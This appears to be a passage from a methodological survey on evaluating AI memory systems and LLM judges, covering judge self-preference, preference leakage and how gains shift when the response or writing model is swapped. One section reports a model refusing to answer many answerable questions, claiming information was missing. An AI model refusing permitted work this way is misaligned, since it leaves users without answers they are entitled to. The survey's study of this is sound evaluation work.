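Researchers often check a generated test by comparing models' scores on it with their scores on a human-written test. Yuan and colleagues introduced BenchMaker in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) and reported a correlation of about 0.97 with MMLU-Pro scores. When they ran BenchMaker with seven generators for SILENCER, the average correlation was only 0.68. One difference is that the SILENCER runs used 50 questions per subject instead of 500, which makes the scores noisier.

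A correlation of 0.97 between scores on a human-written test and a model-written test doesn't rule out a large self-bias. For example, twelve models might score 35%, 40%, 45% and so on up to 90% on the human-written test. The model in fourth place, with 75%, then writes a new test. The other eleven models score the same as before, but the model that wrote the test scores 91% and moves into first place. The two sets of scores still have a correlation of 0.97, because the other models' scores match exactly and cover a wide range, which outweighs one error of 16 points.

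CroissantMiner shows the same problem with real scores. Arda and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.903 between the two sets of reference answers for ten single-pass systems, excluding the two seed models. When the seed models, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.5, are included, the correlation is still about 0.85, although their scores changed by 0.257 and 0.190 respectively.

The same five of the twelve models take the top five places under both seeds, which keeps the correlation high. But changing the seed reverses the order of eight of the ten pairs among those five. Some of these reversals involve small differences that could be due to chance, but a reader choosing between the best models would get a different answer depending on the seed.

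A report on a generated test should therefore show how much each model's score changes under a second set of reference answers, especially the score of the model that wrote the first set. The second set can cover only part of the test. In CroissantMiner, it covered 290 entries with three ratings each, less than a tenth of the 9,595 ratings required for the full set.

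## Judges that favour their own or related models' text

A judge can favour its own text or a related model's, even when it didn't write the test. To measure this bias, researchers have to separate it from the quality of the text.

The raw gap between a judge's scores for its own text and for other models' text can reflect both self-preference and differences in quality. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists these gaps for ten judges. On average, Kimi K2.6 scored its own text 1.09 points higher than other models' text, and GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 points higher, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared in a controlled comparison.

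### Subtracting a trusted score

*Beyond the Surface* estimates quality separately and subtracts it. Suppose a judge compares its own answer with another model's. Let δ be the true difference in quality and b the judge's bias toward itself. The chance that it picks its own answer is σ(δ + b), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. For an unbiased judge, the chance is σ(δ). The DBG score (the difference between the biased judge and a "gold" judge) is the average gap over all questions:

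$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\big].$$

A judge's self-preference is measured as the share of comparisons in which it picks its own text, minus the share in which the gold judgment picks that judge's text. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 decide the gold judgment by vote.

In one test, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B each judged the same pairs of their answers. Qwen's share of the wins was 54.5% according to the gold judgment, 52.3% when Qwen judged, and 50.0% when Llama judged. Qwen therefore underrated itself by 2.2 points, and Llama overrated itself by 4.5. Without the gold judgment, the difference between the two judges would have looked like mild self-preference by Qwen.

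The gold judgment can also be wrong. It agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 comparisons, although the two gave similar overall win rates (66% and 63%).

A high DBG score can also result from poor judgment rather than bias. The tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7 points when its answers were compared with those of Llama 3.1 70B. A judge that chooses at random gives itself about half the wins. If its answers deserve to win only 8% of the time, its DBG score is about 42 points even though it doesn't prefer its own text.

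### Comparing answers of equal quality

Another way to remove the effect of quality is to compare only answers that are about equally good. For *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 20 models' answers to 100 questions. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other.

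Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones, seeing every pair in both orders. The researchers counted how often each model chose its own answer both times. As a baseline, they had it judge pairs of other models' answers and counted how often it chose a designated one both times. The difference between the two rates measures self-preference. The table shows six of the 20 models.

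| Judge | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +0.307 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +0.152 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +0.024 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.001 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 23.6% | 38.8% | −0.152 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.229 |

LongCat had the highest self-preference value and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest. Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them, and three had values near zero. A value near zero doesn't always mean a judge is fair. Llama 3.2 3B almost never chose the same answer again when the order of the two answers was swapped, so it had no stable preference to measure.

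The quality matching is fairly rough. GPT-5-Chat's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the cutoff for calling two answers equal. But the main conclusions held when Yang and colleagues used stricter and looser cutoffs.

A bigger problem is that the baseline doesn't remove general preferences, such as one for long answers, as it was intended to. The formula counts each pair of other models' answers in both directions, so any preference for one answer over the other averages out, and the baseline depends only on how consistent the judge is. A judge that writes long answers and prefers long answers from any model would therefore still appear to favour its own.

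### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Questions with checkable answers allow a more direct test. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) had 11 models judge their own answers against those of seven others on math, factual and coding questions. Models that performed better on the tasks chose their own answers more often, and this preference was mostly justified. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a math problem and exactly one of the two answers was right, its own was the right one 96.6% of the time.

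But when Qwen's answer was wrong and the other model's was right, Qwen still chose its own 86% of the time. The two figures are compatible because Qwen was rarely wrong. Suppose a judge answers 96 of 100 such problems correctly and chooses its own answer every time it is right. If it also chooses its own answer on three of the other four, it is correct in 96 of the 99 cases where it chose itself, but it has misjudged three of the four problems it got wrong.

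The 86% probably includes ordinary errors as well as bias. A judge that misread a problem when solving it may misread it again when grading, and then prefer any answer with the same mistake. To separate the two, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes measuring how much a judge prefers a wrong answer from a similarly capable model, and counting only the judge's additional preference for its own wrong answers as self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that having judges reason at length before giving a verdict reduced the problem, which would help with either errors or bias.

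### Keeping the answer and changing the judge

A judge may also favor text from other models in its family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four model families, and no judge graded its own text. Judges from each family compared answers from all four in every pairing and in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments.

Awuni and colleagues kept the answers the same and compared judges. They asked whether a family's answers won more often under a judge from that family than under the other three. Measuring how much more often a judge chooses its own family than the others would overstate the bias of judges from strong families, because those families' answers deserve to win more often.

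The first two columns give the share of comparisons that each family won. The last column can be calculated from the first, because each judge's four shares always average 50%.

| Family | Under its own judge | Under the other judges | Family preference | Obvious measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | +7.6 | +16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | +3.4 | +5.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | +8.4 | +5.7 |
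| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | +7.6 | −0.4 |

(Llama's 3.4 is calculated from unrounded shares.) Qwen and Yi favour their own families equally. The obvious measure makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look fair because Qwen's answers were stronger and Yi's were weaker.

These figures may understate the preference, because Awuni and colleagues counted a case as a tie if the judge reversed its verdict when the answers changed places. This happened in 55.4% of cases. Among the consistent verdicts alone, the average preference was 21.1 points rather than 6.7, though this subset gives more weight to some judges than others.

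Judges may favour their own family's text partly because it is familiar. Each token of that text was about twice as predictable to them as tokens from other families' text. Accounting for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. The researchers don't claim that predictability causes the preference, and more predictable text might also be better.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) also compares judges on the same answers, but uses ranks so that strict and generous judges count equally. Every judge of the medical answers ranked its own answer 0.32 to 2.94 places higher than outside judges did. Two other measures gave different results for the same judges, so the choice of measure may be one reason nine of the 20 judges in Yang and colleagues' study seemed to disfavour themselves, though the models and questions also differed.

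### Preferences passed on through training text

A model can also pick up a judge's preferences by training on text that the judge or a related model wrote, which can lead the judge to overrate it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this effect "preference leakage" in their paper of the same name, and they call the trained model a student.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of the same base model on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge these student models against one another.

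For two students and the two judges that trained them, let W₁₂ be the win rate that student 1 gets from judge 2, and so on. A₁ is the average of student 1's two win rates, and A₂ is the average of student 2's. The preference leakage score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W_{11}-A_1}{A_1}+\frac{W_{22}-A_2}{A_2}\right].$$

If each student wins 62% of comparisons under its own judge and 38% under the other's, both averages are 50%. The score is 24% because 62% is 24% higher than 50%, so it is a relative change in the win rate, not a difference in percentage points.

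Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training text. These scores are for student models based on Mistral 7B, averaged over two benchmarks.

| Who wrote the training text | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A student of the judge, using the same prompts | 19.3% |
| A student of the judge, using different prompts | 22.3% |
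| A model in the same series as the judge | 8.9% |
| A model in the same family but a different series | 2.8% |

The second and third rows test inheritance, where one model is trained on the judge's text and another is trained on that model's text. The preference was almost as strong after this extra step. In the last two rows, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash still wrote the training text. The judges were GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro in the same-series test, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro in the other. The 2.8% may be low partly because these older models were weaker judges.

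GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no leakage as a pair, scoring −0.1% with Mistral students and 1.7% with Qwen students, while every pair that included Gemini scored at least 16%. When a judge compares two students, one student's gain is the other's loss, so a single biased judge makes both parts of the score positive. Gemini may therefore have been responsible for most of the effect.

Judges were no better than chance at identifying their students' answers, so asking a judge whether its student wrote an answer won't reveal the bias. A small classifier trained to identify which of the three students wrote an answer was right 82% of the time, which suggests that the students had learned distinctive patterns. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the leakage score for the GPT and Gemini judges fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

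The bias also depends on how the student uses the generator's text. Putting a few of the generator's answers in the prompt, without any training, gave a score of −2.7%, so a method that only adds another model's text to the prompt may be less exposed to this bias than one that trains on it.

Preference leakage can bias the measured gain of a new method over a baseline even if both start from the same response model. If only the new method fine-tunes that model, the answers come from differently trained models, and the judge may prefer one set for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

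### A gain that more than doubles under one judge

Song, Long and Chang (2026), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation as a Cooperative Decision-Making Problem*, report that the gain from their method, CoRAG, depends heavily on the judge. CoRAG trains a response model together with a reranker, which chooses the documents the response model reads. They compared it with two earlier methods, InstructRAG and RetRobust, on 1,399 factual questions from the PopQA dataset. They scored answers with a pattern-matching rule, which checks whether an answer contains a correct name or phrase, and with judges, which are given the question and the list of correct answers and reply yes or no.

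| Scored by | InstructRAG | RetRobust | CoRAG | CoRAG's gain over InstructRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | 66.2% | 56.7% | 71.3% | +5.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.6% | 25.5% | 89.2% | +13.6 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 54.9% | 65.9% | +5.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 59.7% | 34.1% | 64.3% | +4.6 |
| Qwen3-VL | 60.7% | 57.3% | 66.1% | +5.4 |

Song and colleagues fine-tuned CoRAG from the same Llama model that served as a judge, and they suggest this link as the reason for the larger gap. But InstructRAG (Wei, Chen and Meng, 2024) was also trained from Llama 3 8B Instruct, and by default that model also wrote the explanations used in training, so preference leakage should favor InstructRAG too.

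RetRobust's scores are further evidence against a simple family preference. Wei and colleagues retrained RetRobust on the same Llama model, and Song and colleagues list that version among their baselines. Yet the Llama judge gave RetRobust less than half the score that GPT-4o did.

The form of the answers may explain more. CoRAG's prompt asks the model to extract evidence from each document, explain it and then answer. A small judge might accept a well-argued wrong answer that GPT-4o would reject. Llama accepted 89.2% of CoRAG's answers and GPT-4o accepted 65.9%, so at least 23% of the answers passed with Llama but failed with GPT-4o. For InstructRAG, the minimum is about 15%. Reading a sample of these answers could show what Llama was accepting.

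An evaluator could test for family preference directly by training a Qwen model with each method and having the same Llama judge grade the answers. If CoRAG's gain is still about 13 points, a preference for Llama text doesn't explain it.

The evidence for a gain of about five points is good. Pattern matching is the less independent check, because CoRAG's training rewarded answers that contained the correct text. But GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen come from three different companies, and their results are within a point of each other. Song and colleagues average all five rows, which gives CoRAG a lead of 6.8 points. Without the Llama judge, the average lead is 5.0. Averaging several judges doesn't remove one judge's distortion, so readers need to see each judge's result.

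### Three judges with nearly the same ranking

Sometimes the expected bias doesn't appear. *IGENBENCH* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models that create infographics from written instructions. The main judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered narrow yes/no questions about each image, such as whether a chart includes every item in the data. Two of the image models, Nanobanana and Nanobanana-Pro, were also Google's.

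To check for favoritism, they ran 30 of the 600 test cases again with judges from two other companies, Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5V and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The rank correlation between any two judges was at least 0.95. All three judges ranked Nanobanana-Pro first. Google's Gemini ranked Nanobanana fourth, one place lower than the other two judges did.

Tang and colleagues also point out that Gemini gave Google's models lower scores than the other judges did. This is only weak evidence that Gemini doesn't favour them, since it scored all ten models lower than the other judges did. A fairer check is to subtract each judge's average score for the ten models from its scores for Google's models. Google's two models together are then 0.28 above average under Gemini, 0.29 under GLM and 0.28 under GPT-5 mini, on a scale from 0 to 1.

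The judges probably had less room for favoritism here than in a comparison of essays or chatbot replies, because they were grading images instead of prose and most of the questions had answers they could check by looking. Li and colleagues likewise found the least preference leakage on questions with definite answers, such as math problems.

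## Does a method's gain survive a change of response model?

Even a fair judge grades only the answers it receives, and those depend on the response model. A memory method may beat its baseline because it supplies better information, or because the chosen response model handles the baseline's text poorly. An evaluator can check whether the gain depends on the response model by giving the same texts to a different one.

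### How to swap the response model

The evaluator runs the writing model once and saves its output as frozen content. Each response model then answers every question twice, once with the new method's text and once with the baseline's. The questions, prompts and judge stay the same. For question i and response model r, the gain is

$$d_i(r) = \text{new}_i(r) - \text{baseline}_i(r),$$

where a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average over all questions is D(r), the method gain. The effect of replacing response model r with r′ is the average of

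$$d_i(r') - d_i(r).$$

As in any paired comparison, the spread of these values gives the margin of error.

The baseline also needs to be rerun when the response model changes. When Yang and colleagues gave their frozen memories to a second response model, the average gain was 0.10 higher than with the first, but about 0.07 of that difference arose because the second model scored lower without the memories. If they had reused the first model's baseline scores, the gain would have appeared to rise by only about 0.03.

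The average gain can hide many changes on individual questions. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) compares memory systems with plain retrieval, which searches the raw chat history. It counts the questions that only the memory system gets right (the "memory benefit") and those that only retrieval gets right (the "memory tax"). With one response model, the memory system SimpleMem scored 73.6% on LongMemEval, while a single round of plain retrieval scored 77.6%. SimpleMem's tax was 12.0%, so its benefit must have been 8.0%. The four-point difference is therefore the net result of losing about 60 of the 500 questions and gaining about 40.

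A method can also help two response models on different questions. Yang and colleagues' two models usually agreed on a memory's effect, but most of that agreement was on memories that made no difference. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.58.

The evaluator also has to decide what to freeze. If the search step uses only keywords and embeddings, both response models can receive the same prompt, and Yang and colleagues checked that every request matched. But in some systems the response model also rewrites the query or decides whether to search again, so if the evaluator freezes only the memory store, the new model changes the search as well as the answer.

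### Why a gain depends on the response model

*The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) gives a minimal example. A question has two equally likely answers, yes and no. The memory is either empty or contains the right answer. One response model always answers "no", while the other uses the memory if it can. The table gives each model's expected accuracy.

| Memory | Always answers "no" | Uses the memory |
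|---|---|---|
| Empty | 50% | 50% |
| Contains the answer | 50% | 100% |

Filling the memory adds nothing with one response model and 50 points with the other. If a lab fills the memory first and then improves the response model, the whole improvement appears to come from the response model, whereas in the opposite order it appears to come from the memory. The lab can measure the memory's gain with a particular response model, but it can't tell from the scores alone how much of the combined improvement to credit to the memory and how much to the response model.

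### One comparison with three different results

Wang compared giving the response model the full chat history, about 115,000 tokens, with plain retrieval, which selects only about 5,000 of them. Neither condition uses a writing model, so none has to be held fixed when the response model changes.

| Response model | Questions | Retrieval | Full history | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 500 | 47.2% | 49.8% | +2.6 |
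| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 56.0% | 70.0% | +14.0 |
| Claude Sonnet | 300 | 44.7% | 14.0% | −30.7 |

With GPT-4o-mini, the difference between retrieval and the full history could easily be chance. A lab that tested only Gemini would probably recommend the full history, while one that tested only Sonnet would recommend retrieval.

Sonnet did so badly largely because it refused to answer many of the questions. When given the full history, it replied to 188 of the 300 questions that it couldn't find the information. It refused 70% of the questions about a single fact the user had mentioned. It refused only 7% of the questions about the user's preferences, but answered 83% of them incorrectly.

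The models didn't answer the same questions, though. For each model, Wang used the first questions in the benchmark's order, which sorts them by type. Gemini's 100 appear to be 70 questions about a single fact from the user and 30 that combine several sessions. The full history lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on single-fact questions from 75.7% to 70.0% but raised it on multi-session questions from 24.1% to 36.8%. Part of the contrast between models may therefore come from differences in the questions.

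In Wang's other results, GPT-4o-mini scored 61.4% with retrieval and 60.2% with the full history on 88 of Gemini's 100 questions. So the two models' gains still differ by about 15 points on nearly the same questions. But with only 100 questions, Gemini's gain has a margin of error of 7 to 17 points, depending on how often it answered a question correctly under only one of the two conditions.

Sonnet's loss of 30.7 points is too large for the mix of question types to explain. GPT-4o-mini's worst result with the full history on any of the six types was a loss of 26.7 points, on the benchmark's 30 preference questions, so no mix of those types would give GPT-4o-mini a loss as large as Sonnet's.

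Wang also tested Sonnet on 100 questions with the history cut to about 47,000 tokens. Sonnet refused less often, and its accuracy was 38%, compared with 14% on the full history. Shortening the history probably explains only part of this improvement, because the 100 questions were also easier. Sonnet's score with retrieval rose from 44.7% to 61.0% on them. Even with the shortened history, Sonnet scored 23 points lower than with retrieval, while Gemini scored 14 points higher with the full history than with retrieval on the same 100 questions.

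Question type can matter just as much when the memory stays fixed. When *ContextFact* replaced Qwen3.5-27B with Claude Opus 5.5 as the response model and kept the same stored memories, accuracy rose by 28.1 points on open-domain questions and 9.9 points on questions that combine several facts. Across all questions, no change of response model moved accuracy by more than about 8 points. The choice of response model would therefore look much more important on a test with a large share of open-domain questions.

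### Notes that help weaker coding models and hurt stronger ones

*REM* (2026) found another reversal, this time with memory for coding agents. Five models received memory from earlier coding work, with the same rules for using it. Without memory, they solved between 20% and 53% of the tasks. The three weakest models gained 1.0 to 4.1 points from a guidance document, while the two strongest lost 2.0 to 9.1 points with every form of memory tested. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, fell from 47.5% to 39.4%.

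The suggested explanation is that the notes help a model that doesn't know where to start, but distract one that would have found the bug without them. The pattern remained when each task was given its ideal document, so poor search doesn't explain it. Most of these results come from a single run per model, so the individual gains are uncertain. The main evidence for the pattern is that all three weaker models gained while both stronger ones lost.

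### A weak baseline can survive the swap

Changing the response model won't reveal a badly set up baseline. Wang compared Mem0 with plain retrieval on 88 questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the response model. When retrieval used MiniLM, a small embedding model, it scored 61.4% and Mem0 scored 72.7%. When it used a newer OpenAI embedding model, retrieval scored 73.9%, 1.2 points above Mem0.

In one benchmark question, a user asks how long their daily commute is. The correct answer is 45 minutes each way, but MiniLM retrieved a passage from another context that mentioned an hour, and the response model repeated that figure. The OpenAI embeddings retrieved the right passage.

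The 1.2-point loss is one question out of 88, so Mem0 and the better baseline are effectively tied. The MiniLM comparison was unfair because Mem0 used OpenAI embeddings. If an evaluator had kept MiniLM and tried several response models, Mem0 might have won with all of them.

### Eleven memory systems against plain retrieval

He and colleagues tested eleven memory systems on LongMemEval and two other benchmarks. PersonaMem-v2 has multiple-choice questions about preferences that users reveal indirectly, and MINT-Eval tests whether a system can keep track of changing and easily confused information. They ran every system with each of Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.6 Luna, using the same embedding model throughout. A matching rule scored the multiple-choice answers, and Qwen3.6-27B judged the other answers and any replies the rule couldn't read.

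The baseline searches the raw history once, and the response model writes a query for a second search if it decides it needs more information. The memory systems scored below this baseline in 90 of 99 comparisons. In 27 of the 33 combinations of system and benchmark, they scored lower with all three response models. The table gives the difference from the baseline for the other six combinations.

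| System and benchmark | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.6-27B | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlugMem, MINT-Eval | −4.7 | +0.1 | +3.3 |
| Mem-T, MINT-Eval | +0.9 | −2.7 | +3.9 |
| MemOS, PersonaMem-v2 | +1.0 | +1.5 | −6.7 |
| MemoryOS, PersonaMem-v2 | +0.9 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
| LightMem, PersonaMem-v2 | +0.2 | −1.7 | −2.5 |
| Memory-R2, PersonaMem-v2 | +2.0 | −0.3 | −4.2 |

The finding that these systems rarely beat plain retrieval therefore holds across the three models. The exceptions vary more from model to model, and many of the positive differences are small enough to be chance, such as PlugMem's +0.1, which is about two questions out of 1,557.

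A stronger model doesn't always favor PlugMem either. On LongMemEval, PlugMem's differences were −4.2, −5.6 and −20.0. The last figure comes from 100 questions instead of 500. But He and colleagues chose them to match the benchmark's mix of question types, which avoids the main problem with Wang's subsets.

The baseline's performance also depends on the model. On LongMemEval, the second round of searching added 2.0 points with Qwen3.5-4B and 8.0 with Luna. If the baseline used only one round, PlugMem's differences from it on MINT-Eval would be −4.3, +4.7 and +7.9. Readers therefore need to know whether "plain retrieval" means one round of searching or two.

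### Separating the response model from the writing model

For most of the systems, this comparison changes the writing model and the response model together. In PlugMem, for example, Luna replaces Qwen3.5-4B both in writing the memories and in answering from them, so the change from −4.7 to +3.3 could come from better memories, better use of them, or both.

Unlike the other methods, Mem-T and Memory-R2 come with their own trained writing models, which He and colleagues kept, so only the response model changes in their rows. Both still switch between gains and losses. The response model also writes the baseline's second query, so some of that switching may come from the baseline's search.

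For a more controlled test, He and colleagues built memories with each of the three models and had all three answer from each set. They kept the retrieved text the same unless a system needed a language model to search, in which case they reran the search with the new response model. When a weaker response model replaced a stronger one and the stored memories stayed the same, many systems lost more accuracy than plain retrieval did. The researchers call this "additional fragility".

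Suppose a memory system falls from 80% to 65% with a weaker response model, while plain retrieval falls from 82% to 74%. The method gain D then falls from −2 to −9 points. A lab that tests such a system with a strong response model will overestimate how well it compares with retrieval for someone using a weaker one.

The fragility finding may depend on which form of retrieval is the baseline. In the main comparison on LongMemEval, moving from Qwen3.5-4B to Luna raised the score of one-round retrieval by 11.8 points and that of two-round retrieval by 17.8. Nine of the eleven memory systems changed by more than one-round retrieval did, but only three changed by more than two-round retrieval did. This is only a rough check, because most of the writing models also changed in this comparison.

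Changing the response model sometimes makes little difference because the memory contains too little for a better model to use. *MemoryTax* (2026), a separate paper with a similar title, had three response models answer from the same memory graph, which GPT-4o-mini had written for the Zep system. GPT-4o-mini scored 43%, GPT-6 Luna 43% and Claude Opus 5.5 45%. On a graph written by Opus 5.5, the same models scored 66%, 71% and 87%. An evaluator who tested only the first graph might conclude that the choice of response model hardly matters.

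### The same order with smaller gaps

*Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (Ding and Wu, 2026) tests whether memory systems accept valid updates but keep old facts when new evidence is unreliable. In one kind of test, a tool reports an outdated setting, which shouldn't replace the current one. The 224 questions cover current and earlier values, where information came from and how it changed.

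Ding and Wu had six memory systems store the conversations once, then had Gemini 3 Flash and then Qwen3-32B answer from the same memories. They also ran plain retrieval with both models, so each system's gain over plain retrieval can be calculated for each model.

| System | Score, Gemini | Score, Qwen | Gain over retrieval, Gemini | Gain over retrieval, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 88.4% | 72.8% | +20.1 | +13.4 |
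| Cognee | 81.7% | 68.3% | +13.4 | +8.9 |
| LangMem | 65.2% | 60.3% | −3.1 | +0.9 |
| Graphiti | 62.5% | 61.6% | −5.8 | +2.2 |
| MemoryOS | 60.3% | 51.8% | −8.0 | −7.6 |
| Mem0 | 41.5% | 41.5% | −26.8 | −17.9 |
| Plain retrieval | 68.3% | 59.4% | – | – |

Only two of the six systems, LangMem and Graphiti, switched places, and their scores were already too close to separate statistically. The rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) was 0.94, the highest possible value for six systems unless the order is identical. But the gap between A-MEM and Mem0 shrank by a third, from 46.9 points to 31.3.

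Ding and Wu conclude that the results reflect the memories and not the response model. That is reasonable for the systems' ranking, but the size of each system's advantage clearly depends on both. The correlation also leaves out the baseline. When the response model changes, LangMem and Graphiti both go from slightly worse than plain retrieval to slightly better, though these differences are two to thirteen questions and could be chance.

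The gap probably shrank because Qwen was worse at using information about sources. Even with the full history, it answered only 41.2% of the source questions correctly, compared with Gemini's 73.5%. This weakness hurts a system that preserves sources more than one that has lost them. Ding and Wu checked the source questions each system got wrong when Gemini was the response model. For Mem0, the stored text lacked the necessary information in 20 of 27 errors, compared with 2 of 8 for A-MEM. Mem0's memories therefore held less source information for Qwen to fail to use, which may be why Mem0's score stayed at 41.5%.

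Full history also beat plain retrieval with every response model in this study, by 20.5 points with Gemini, 18.7 with Qwen and 23.6 with GPT-5.4. The same kind of comparison reversed in Wang's tests. One possible reason for the difference is that Ding and Wu's histories average about 22 sessions, compared with about 50 in LongMemEval, so the response models had less text to search through. The two studies also used different response models.

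### Eight comparisons that kept their sign

*RAG in a Trenchcoat* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) tested whether a response model acts on remembered information without a reminder. In one scenario, a user mentions in passing that every public part of a web service must limit how often people can send requests. Much later, the user asks for a password-reset feature. The answer passes only if the feature has such a limit.

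They compared LangMem, which stores separate facts, with BRIDGE, a simple system of their own. BRIDGE keeps notes on blocks of conversation along with the original text. They saved the text that each system gave to GPT-4.1-mini, then gave the same text to two other response models. The table shows BRIDGE's pass rate minus LangMem's, in percentage points.

| Test | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 7B |
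|---|---|---|---|
| Apply a stated rule | −45.0 | −47.4 | −29.1 |
| Avoid a banned approach | −35.0 | −7.6 | −32.6 |
| Follow a coding style shown by example | +34.6 | +45.1 | +61.3 |
| Follow a procedure shown by example | +33.3 | +25.7 | +22.0 |

In all eight comparisons with a new response model, the method that originally scored higher still did. LangMem did better when the user had stated a rule, and BRIDGE did better when the user had only shown a pattern by example. But the original gaps were all at least 33 points, so they could change a lot without reversing. Two of them changed by about 27 points, and a change that large could easily reverse the five- or ten-point gains that many papers report.

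Some of this change may be due to chance, because each test has only 20 scenarios. The gap on banned approaches fell from 35.0 points to 7.6 with Llama. But when Liu and colleagues repeated the whole test with GPT-4.1-mini, BRIDGE scored 64.7% and LangMem 76.5% in one run, a gap of 11.8 points. They don't interpret differences below about 15 points.

The stated-rule test shows that a gap can hold under all three response models and still have little to do with what the systems store. BRIDGE retrieved the passage with the rule in all 20 scenarios, but GPT-4.1-mini often failed to follow it. Liu and colleagues then added a step that picked out the user's standing rules and listed them at the top of the prompt. The pass rate rose from 52.6% to 94.7%, above LangMem's 80.0% in the original test, although the stored and retrieved text stayed the same. Adding a general summary instead lowered the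 pass rate to 40.0%, so an extra model call alone doesn't explain the improvement. The new list also came with an instruction to apply the rules, which may account for some of the gain. Swapping the response model could not have revealed that BRIDGE lost mainly because of how it presented the rule, since the swap kept both the memories and the prompt layout fixed.

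## Crossing writing models with response models

Swapping the response model while keeping the stored text fixed tests only the response role. An evaluator can also give one response model text from two different writing models. That result is harder to interpret because one of the writing models is often the response model itself. If that model scores higher with its own text, it may be the better writing model, or its text may suit it better than it would suit other models.

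### One swap, two explanations

*CoEvoSkills* (2026) tests "skills", which are instructions that a model writes for a type of task and follows later. GPT-5.2 completed 69.8% of the tasks with its own skills and 65.0% with skills from Claude Opus 4.6. The paper attributes the 4.8-point difference to the match between the skills and the model using them, but GPT-5.2 may simply write better skills. An evaluator would also have to give GPT-5.2's skills to Opus, which scored 71.1% with its own, to find out. If Opus also gained 4.8 points, better writing would explain the whole difference.

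In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each write notes on 48 invented histories, then answer 160 questions per history from both sets of notes. The correct answers were random codes, so neither model could know them from training. Goyal and Ray scored the responses by exact matching instead of using a judge.

| Notes from | Llama answers | Qwen answers |
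|---|---|---|
| Llama | 37.6% | 33.9% |
| Qwen | 47.5% | 47.2% |

Qwen was the better writing model for both response models. Llama's accuracy rose by 9.9 points with Qwen's notes, and Qwen's fell by 13.3 points with Llama's. A lab that tested only Qwen as the response model would see only the drop, and might conclude that Qwen needs notes in its own style. In an earlier check, Qwen's notes had kept 85.6% of the required evidence, compared with 64.5% for Llama's. When the models filled in a fixed schema instead of writing free-form notes, switching the writing model changed accuracy by at most 0.11 points.

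### Splitting a score into four parts

A crossed design runs every writing model w with every response model r. Each score then splits into

$$\text{score}(w,r) = \mu + W_w + R_r + I_{wr}.$$

Here μ is the overall mean. The writing effect W is how far the average score with w's text lies above or below μ, and the response effect R is the same for the scores of response model r. The interaction I is whatever remains:

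$$I_{wr} = \text{score}(w,r) - \text{mean for } w - \text{mean for } r + \mu.$$

A model's same-model advantage is the interaction in the grid cell where it is both the writing model w and the response model r. It is positive if the model scores higher with its own text than expected from its average scores in the two roles.

In Goyal and Ray's grid, Qwen's notes score 11.6 points higher than Llama's on average, while both diagonal interactions are only +0.8. These interactions are always equal in a two-by-two grid, so it can't show which model has an advantage with its own notes. The +0.8 result also depends on the measure. Goyal and Ray's planned test measured the share of its accuracy that each model kept after switching to the other model's notes, and by that measure the other model's notes were slightly better on average.

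In larger grids, the average same-model advantage is simply the mean of the diagonal scores minus the overall mean. Each model appears on the diagonal exactly once in each role, so the writing and response effects cancel in the subtraction.

### Nine scores on LoCoMo

*Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* includes a grid that tests three models as both writing models and response models. In its method, SoMem, the writing model sorts a conversation into linked documents by topic. The response model can search these documents and the original messages they cite. The researchers froze each writing model's documents and had every response model use them to answer the same 1,540 LoCoMo questions. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers.

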